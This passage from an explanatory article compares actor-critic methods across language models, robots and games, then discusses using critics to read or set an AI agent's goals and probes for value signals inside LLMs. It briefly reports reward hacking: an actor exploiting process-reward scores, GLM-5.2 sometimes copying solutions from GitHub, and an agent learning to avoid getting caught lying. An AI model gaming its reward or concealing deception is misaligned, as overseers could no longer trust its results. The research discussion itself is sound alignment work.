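| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Actor only | Clipping without GAE | One transformer |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | GAE with different clipping | Transformers, separate |

The division of roles holds for every system except R1-Zero, but the similarity is loose. An engineer can learn from it that the critic has to keep up with a changing actor, but not much about how to train either one.

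The update equations are a better guide to which findings carry over. OpenAI Five, the robot hand and InstructGPT use the same equations with different settings, and privileged critics have helped with both robots and language models. Findings carry over less well when the equations differ. For example, TD3 takes the lower of two predictions, but averaging them worked better for Liu's language models.

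The systems share no common network design. The learning method doesn't seem to require a particular one, since Tseng and colleagues replaced a Go program's convolutional network with a transformer and trained it in much the same way.

### What happens after an action

When a language model adds a token, the next state is always the old text plus that token. With a perfect critic, the token's TD error therefore equals its advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that this simplification depends on known transitions.

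A robot's TD error also includes luck. Suppose a robot always closes its fingers the same way. Half the time the block settles, leading to a state with a value of 0.8, and half the time it slips, leading to a state with a value of 0.4. The value beforehand is 0.6, so even a perfect critic gives TD errors of +0.2 and −0.2, although the action's true advantage is 0.

Known transitions also let a V critic compare actions before one is taken. A program can append each candidate token to the text and score the result, much as AlphaZero scores the position after each move. A robot needs either a Q critic or a prediction of each movement's result, such as the generated videos that RynnValue scores.

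Agents fall between these cases. In the household simulation that Liang and colleagues used, the model writes its reasoning and then a command, and only the command reaches the simulator. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and actions, which query or alter it. A single rollout can therefore contain thousands of tokens with known results and a few commands whose results are uncertain.

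Text is also easy to restore to an earlier state. GRPO only has to return to the prompt, and VinePPO can also restart partway through an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues note that restarting from an intermediate point is rare in reinforcement learning. Gym, a standard software interface for test tasks, only lets a program reset to the start of an episode. Go and chess, like text, allow a return to any position. With a physical robot, someone has to put everything back by hand, and it never ends up in exactly the same place.

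For an agent, restoring the text may not be enough. *AgentRL* (2025) defines an agent's state as the text it has seen and the state of its environment. If an agent deletes a file, giving the agent the earlier text again does not bring the file back. Developers have to save and restore the whole environment, so each extra attempt takes more work than it does for a mathematics problem.

### Where the policy and the reward come from

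Researchers disagree about how starting with a capable model affects training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that pretraining already concentrates probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes updates less noisy and PPO's safeguards less important. In their experiments with human preferences, clipping, one of those safeguards, affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and removing it did no meaningful harm.

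Kazemnejad and colleagues start from the same fact but argue for using more computation to get each update right when the model is already capable. A random policy, they say, improves fastest by collecting more attempts, even if each update is rough. Both views may suit the tasks they were tested on. Ahmadian's team trained models on conversations and summaries, while Kazemnejad's used mathematics problems, where one bad step can ruin a solution. The finding about clipping doesn't extend to all language models, because changing the clipping produced most of the improvement in Hou and colleagues' mathematics tests.

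Fixed and learned rewards each appear in more than one field, though the source of the reward is another common point of contrast. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the reward in standard reinforcement learning as a fixed part of the environment, which RLHF replaces with a learned model of human preferences. But Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on learned preferences, and R1-Zero, a language model, learned from a program that checked its answers. OpenAI Five's bonuses are between the two kinds, because people chose them as a stand-in for progress towards winning.

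### Is a reply one action or many?

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF is closer to a one-step choice than to sequential control. The reward model scores only the finished reply, so they treat the whole reply as one action. The main appeal of this view, given in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that the model has no unknown environment to explore.

The two descriptions are closer than they sound. The probability of a reply y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

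$$R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where R is the reply's total reward and y<sub><t</sub> is the text before token t. REINFORCE therefore makes exactly the same update whether a 500-token reply counts as one action or as 500, provided that every token gets the same weight. A critic gives the tokens different weights, but at λ = 1 even that leaves the average update unchanged. The practical question is whether telling the tokens apart removes enough noise to justify the cost of a critic.

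To test this, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with PPO, using λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell each time they lowered λ, so the bias that bootstrapping added did more harm than the noise it removed would have done. The best version, at λ = 1, still used a critic as a baseline, so this experiment is evidence against bootstrapping, not critics in general. But RLOO, which has no critic and gives the whole reply one weight, consistently beat PPO across their models and datasets.

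*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to reasoning models. GRPO assumes that the state is just the sequence of tokens so far and that every token gets an equal share of the credit. The paper shows that with these assumptions, and leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO amounts to a form of supervised learning. The model writes answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. On school word problems and Countdown, a number puzzle, this simpler method did about as well as GRPO.

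The equivalence is real, but it is less damaging than the title suggests. Every REINFORCE update has this form, because it always scales the log-probability of something the policy did. A task with known transitions can still have many steps. In self-play, a Go position also follows entirely from the moves so far, and the only reward comes at the end. Treating a whole game as one choice from an enormous list of move sequences would ignore the intermediate positions that AlphaZero evaluates. GRPO resembles a one-step method mainly because it gives every token in a response equal credit, whereas a critic can give different tokens different credit.

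*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that the one-step view ignores that a language model writes one token at a time, and that it rules out rewards for individual tokens. A stronger objection comes from agents that take several turns. In *Turn-PPO* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues trained models on WebShop, a simulated shop, and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad push can be impossible to undo. Training with GRPO often collapsed abruptly on both. Li and colleagues attribute this to the environment's responses, which add variation that the model can't control, and to GRPO giving every turn the same advantage even though some turns matter much more than others.

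They found PPO more stable, and improved it by treating each turn as one action. The critic makes a prediction V<sub>n</sub> just before the model's n-th response. If the only reward r comes at the end, the TD errors are

$$\delta_n=\gamma V_{n+1}-V_n \quad\text{for earlier turns, and}\quad \delta_N=r-V_N \quad\text{for the last}$$

With one turn, only the second expression remains, and the task becomes a one-step choice. With 20 turns, the critic can credit a useful search on turn 3 before the purchase on turn 20. On this view, whether a task is sequential depends on the number of exchanges with the environment, regardless of how many tokens the model writes.

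It is unsettled whether a critic should predict value at every turn or at every token. Li and colleagues think that predicting at every token makes the critic less accurate, because some steps add a single token and others a whole page of tool output. Hou and colleagues got better results with a value for every token, but they skipped the tool output when computing advantages, which avoids part of this problem. Li's team also concluded that changes within GRPO could not prevent its collapse. That seems too strong as a general claim, since GRPO stayed stable with Hou's clipping and caught up with PPO on Wei's terminal tasks when the batches were large.

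The one-step view fits a chat reply that receives one score. It fits less well for long mathematical reasoning, where VinePPO improved results by assigning credit to individual steps. It fits worst when an agent's commands change what the agent sees next. Lambert expects discounting, which RLHF almost never uses, to become relevant again for such agents.

### What an error does in each place

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between A, which always returns 0.6, and B, which always returns 0.4. As in the earlier REINFORCE example, the log-probability gradient is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the correct average update is 0.05 in favour of A. The cases below add an error of 0.4 to different parts of the system.

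| Where the error is | Effect | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: B earns 0.8 | The average update is 0.05 in favour of B | A better reward |
| Baseline at λ = 1: V(s) is 0.9 instead of 0.5 | The average update is still 0.05 in favour of A, but noisier | More rollouts or a better critic |
| Bootstrapped value at λ = 0: the state after B has a value of 0.8 | The average update is 0.05 in favour of B | Training the critic on what follows B |
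| Q critic: B scores 0.8 | The actor moves towards B | Trying B and recording the result |
| Value in a search: the position after B has a value of 0.8 | The program may play B immediately | Searching further, if later values are accurate |

A wrong reward changes the goal, which is how reward overoptimization arises.

The individual updates are −0.15 for A and +0.25 for B with the wrong baseline, instead of +0.05 for both with the right one, so the error mainly slows training.

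The bootstrapped error initially has the same effect as the wrong reward, but the real return after B is still 0.4, so the critic can learn from it. A higher λ also reduces the error's effect. At λ = 0.95, the average update is 0.045 in favour of A, almost the correct amount.

A Q critic's error is more dangerous when actions are continuous, because the critic can score a movement the robot has never made too highly and lead the actor to choose it. Stored data can't correct that score until the robot tries something similar.

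In a search, the error can change the next move even after training has finished. Averaging may offset an isolated mistake. If the position after B gets 0.8 but the next three positions the search reaches beyond it get the correct 0.4, B's average falls to 0.5, below A's 0.6. Averaging did not offset KataGo's misjudgment of rings.

How training uses a prediction matters, whatever the network is called. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If training adds those scores to the reward, the actor can learn to earn high scores without solving the problem. Shan and colleagues argue that value models resist this exploitation because they are used as a baseline, which does not change the expected objective. This protection is complete only at λ = 1.

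### Critics that write critiques

Some language models fit the everyday meaning of "critic" better than a value function does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, describes CriticGPT. This model writes comments about mistakes in code to help human reviewers judge the work of other models.

CriticGPT writes comments, which cannot be subtracted from a return to compute an advantage. It can still affect training by helping people make better comparisons for a reward model. If it invented a bug and a reviewer believed it, the error would enter the reward, not the baseline. In actor-critic terms, CriticGPT is an actor whose actions are the tokens of its comments. OpenAI trained it with PPO, which normally uses a separate value critic.

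Finding mistakes and predicting rewards are also different skills. Suppose a half-finished proof contains a sign error. A good reviewer points to the error no matter who wrote the proof, but a value critic has to estimate whether this particular actor will notice it. For the same text, the right value might be 0.7 for a strong model that checks its work and 0.1 for a weak one. This helps explain why Shan and colleagues found GPT-5 to be a poor value critic when it lacked enough information about the actor.

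Generative Actor-Critic combines written reasoning with a score, giving the reasoning first. It is still a value critic because training rewards it for predicting the actor's results, and the actor's update uses only the score. A wrong score would therefore mislead the actor just as much even if the analysis before it were well written.

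## Can a critic be used to read or set an agent's goals?

So far, critics have served to train an actor or guide a search. In 2023 Seth Herd, who had built computer models of how the brain makes decisions, proposed using a critic to find out what an agent values and to change it. He argued that this could be easier to do in the critic than in the actor.

Herd imagines a fairly capable AI system that its developers still control. The developers prompt it to think about something they want it to value, such as helping people get what they want. While the relevant concepts are active, the developers strengthen the connections from those concepts to the critic. The critic then gives high scores to plans that involve helping people, and over time those scores also train the actor's habits.

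The edit might be less precise than it sounds. Suppose the critic's score is a weighted sum of the active concepts. Thinking about helping people activates "helping" at a strength of 1 and "being thanked" at 0.8, and each has a weight of 0.1. If the developers add half of each concept's strength to its weight, the weights become 0.6 and 0.5. A plan to win thanks without helping anyone now scores almost as well as a plan to help in secret. Herd accepts that developers would still have to evoke the right concepts and decide what they really want, and that the system's values might shift later.

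Herd's case rests partly on a comparison between the brain and existing AI systems. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five both have critic heads that can draw on everything the shared network has learned, but only AlphaZero uses its critic to choose moves. Herd was unsure whether ChatGPT used a critic.

### Dopamine and the TD error

The link between TD learning and animals is older than the neuroscience. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence?* recounts how Richard Sutton, then a doctoral student in psychology, developed the method in the 1980s from mathematical models of Pavlovian conditioning. In such conditioning, an animal might learn to expect food when it hears a bell.

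In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared TD errors with recordings from monkeys' neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the burst came at the cue. If the juice then failed to arrive, firing dropped at the moment the juice was due.

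For a reward worth 1, with no discount and a cue that arrives without warning, an accurate critic gives these TD errors:

| Event | Reward always follows the cue | Reward follows half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cue appears | +1 | +0.5 |
| Reward arrives | 0 | +0.5 |
| Reward fails to arrive | −1 | −0.5 |

Dopamine responses roughly resemble the error that trains a critic, so a burst of dopamine shows that things are going better than expected, not how much the animal values its situation.

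Many researchers place the actor and critic in or near the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In 2004 John O'Doherty and colleagues scanned people's brains during two learning tasks. Activity in the lower part of the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, followed prediction errors whether or not people had to choose an action. Activity in the upper part followed them only when people had to choose, which suggests that the lower part acts as the critic and the upper part as the actor. Herd instead places the critic mainly in the amygdala and related areas.

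Other findings make dopamine signals harder to interpret. Some dopamine neurons fire in response to punishment, as Brooks and Berns discussed in 2013. Will Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that different dopamine neurons in mice behave as if they had learned more optimistic or more pessimistic predictions, so there may be no single value to read. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman found evidence that dopamine can set how fast mice learn from an action, instead of acting as the error itself. Dopamine responses also depend on recent experience, so they do not measure reward on a fixed scale. For example, four food pellets produce a smaller response in an animal that has recently received ten.

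Evidence from people is less direct. In 2002 the neuroscientist Clay Holroyd proposed that changes in dopamine produce brain responses that scalp electrodes can detect, and that more surprising results produce larger responses. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that a replication two decades later supported the theory, and that Holroyd blames the earlier failure to confirm it on low statistical power. Herd's proposal requires the same system to assign value to abstract ideas such as freedom, which this evidence doesn't show.

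### Byrnes's thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed theory of how abstract ideas acquire value. Byrnes (2026) announced a substantial revision of it in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, and he made further changes in June. He is mainly concerned with future AI systems that learn the way the brain does, not with today's language models.

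Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The first, which includes the cortex and striatum, learns almost all its content during the animal's life. The second, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Innate circuits cannot recognize a learned idea such as "colleague", so something has to connect the two parts.

Byrnes calls the connecting circuits thought assessors. Each one takes the current thought as input and learns to predict one signal from the innate part, such as goosebumps or crying. According to the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes has in mind hundreds to thousands of them. The one that predicts whether the thought is good or bad overall is the closest equivalent of a critic.

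It learns by a rule slightly different from the usual one. If V<sub>t</sub> is its prediction at time t, its target is

$$\text{target}_t = \begin{cases} R & \text{if the innate part supplies its own value } R\\ V_{t+1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose someone who feels cold goes upstairs for a sweater. Nothing rewarding happens during the 30-second walk, so the prediction of reward keeps the person going. Putting on the sweater provides the reward, R, which corrects the earlier predictions.

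A textbook critic predicts the sum of all future rewards, while Byrnes's critic predicts only the next value from the innate part. The two rules agree in Go, because the only reward comes at the end, but they differ for a stubbed toe. If the pain lasts 40 seconds instead of 20, summing makes it about twice as bad, but Byrnes doubts that people judge it that way.

The innate part can also overrule the prediction. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid a cue that came before intensely salty water. When the researchers later made them short of salt, the rats approached the cue at once, before tasting the water in that state. In Byrnes's account, the critic's overall prediction was still negative, but another assessor predicted salt and the innate part responded to that, so reading only the critic would have given the wrong idea of what the rats wanted.

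Asterisk describes the details of the theory as far from validated, but gives some evidence that fits it. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, and these signals could train many separate predictors. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate, so the reward depends on the bird's situation as well as the sound.

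Developers of an AI system could choose its assessors. Some might predict whether a plan is honest or helpful, with their predictions counting towards the reward. Byrnes also suggests adding perhaps 30,000 more, one for each word in a dictionary, that would only show the developers what the system is thinking about.

The hard part of using a critic to set an agent's goals is training the critic. Developers could label videos of people lying, but an agent that learns to dislike watching others deceive people has not necessarily learned to dislike doing it itself. They could label the agent's own actions instead, but they would label only the lies they noticed, and the agent might learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says he knows of no good plan for reliably giving such a system the motives its developers want.

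The 2026 revision also warns against relying on interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Some learned skills may be too hard to describe, like the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if people could understand any one concept in the system, there might be millions, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that kept pausing to inspect its system could lose out to a less careful competitor. Reading a critic's score is much easier, but interpreting it still requires knowing which thought was scored.

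Byrnes now treats the design of the reward function as a research priority. One reason to start with the reward function is that a critic that is still learning may undo an edit to its values. Suppose developers raise a value from 0 to 1, the true return is 0, and each update closes a tenth of the gap between the value and the return. After 20 updates, the value falls to about 0.12. To make the change last, the developers would have to freeze the critic or change the reward.

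### What changing a critic would change

A critic predicts reward, which may differ from what is good for people. If a critic gives a coding agent's half-finished work a value of 0.9, the agent may be about to solve the problem or to copy the solution from GitHub, as GLM-5.2 sometimes did. If the checker doesn't detect the copying, both earn the same reward, so we can't tell from the value which the agent will do.

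Changing the critic may also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. In PPO, editing the critic does not affect the actor until training resumes. Even then, the edit does not change the average update if λ = 1, because the critic is only a baseline. If a chat model's developers discarded the critic after training, there is no critic to edit.

A reader of Herd's proposal raised a related objection about people. Heroin would strongly excite the brain's reward system, yet most people who have never taken it don't want it. The reader argued that the actor stores this preference, which results from everything the person has learned. Someone who examined only the reward circuits would conclude that the person values heroin.

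Herd agreed that the actor controls much of what people do, but replied that the critic controls their choices when they plan. When a person considering heroin imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, the critic scores those outcomes as very bad. If the high scores +8 and the consequences score −20, the plan scores −12, but it scores +8 for someone who never thinks of the consequences.

This reply works for systems that use a critic to compare plans, as AlphaZero does. In those systems, editing the critic could change the next decision. But decisions also depend heavily on the rest of the system. Even if the critic is right about both outcomes, the person can still choose badly, because another part of the system has to bring the consequences to mind.

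Another reader worried that a critic able to value any thought would let an agent reward itself by daydreaming. Herd answers that real rewards have to outweigh imagined ones. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining a meal is still hungry in the evening, and the critic can learn from that. He compares this to an animal learning that a red light predicts food except when a blue light is also on. The reader doubted that this explains how a critic tells imagination from reality, and Herd offered no experiment that tests his explanation.

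### Value signals inside language models

A language model with no critic may still contain information that a critic could use. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou reported in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (February 2026) that a small number of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will answer correctly. A "neuron" here is one of the thousands of numbers that make up the model's internal state at a given layer.

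The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's internal state. The probe learned by temporal-difference (TD) learning to predict the final reward, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is in effect a critic added after training that doesn't influence the model. The researchers then removed the inputs with the smallest weights in the probe and tested how well it still predicted success before the model had written anything.

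The predictions hardly got worse when less than 1% of the probe's inputs were kept. The team calls these remaining inputs "value neurons". They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would give 0.5. The probe's AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests. Question length alone gave 0.62, and did better than the probe on both tests for the smallest model, so part of the signal may be how hard the question looks. By the end of an answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

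Xu and colleagues also looked for "dopamine neurons", whose activity follows the TD error. They split answers into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by having the model finish the answer several times. They then trained a second probe to predict the changes in that chance, using only paragraphs that changed it by more than 0.3. The rank correlation between predicted and estimated changes was fairly weak, averaging 0.28 across the layers of one model. In examples the team selected, one neuron's activity peaked clearly when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

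To test whether the value neurons matter, the team set the top 1% in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model to zero, then gave the model 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for four layers.

| Neurons set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random 1% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |
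| Top 1% of value neurons | 20.3% |

In a narrower test on one layer, removing the value neurons cut accuracy on school word problems from 93.0% to 52.8%. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. The difference between the tasks may partly reflect answer length, since errors have less room to build up in a short factual answer than in a long solution.

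Xu and colleagues call these interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and some of the selected neurons may be unusually active for other reasons. Setting those neurons to zero could disrupt the model's reasoning whether or not they represent value.

Even a clear result would not show that the model pursues the value it represents. A teacher can predict which students will pass an exam without trying to change the outcome, and a language model may represent its chance of success without choosing words to raise it. Training on rewards did not create all of this information, because many of the same value neurons appeared in the original model before any reinforcement learning. At the 1% level, the overlap between the original and trained models was about 0.28 on a scale where identical sets score 1, compared with 0.005 for random sets.

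The team did use the second probe to improve answers. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and a search program kept the one the probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. But the search program, rather than the model, was selecting for high scores. A stronger test of the model itself would be to change its internal value signal for one outcome and see whether it then chose actions that led to that outcome, especially if those actions conflicted with giving the right answer.

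*How's it going?*, a study from New York University, comes closer to such a test. The researchers trained language models to move through a maze of emoji, rewarding them for reaching one symbol and penalizing them for reaching another. They chose symbols with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, and got similar results when they swapped the symbols. They compared the models' internal activity on moves towards each symbol and found an axis running from good to bad.

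Pushing the model's activity along this axis changed its expressed sentiment and confidence, how often it reconsidered its reasoning, and how often it refused requests. The same push also affected a copy of the model that had never seen the maze, so the training apparently used an axis that already existed. Activity along the axis also differed between right and wrong answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence.

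These experiments show that the axis affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot show. They don't show that the model wants the rewarded symbol. The summary's author suspects that the model does not "like" that symbol outside the maze, but the team did not test this rigorously.
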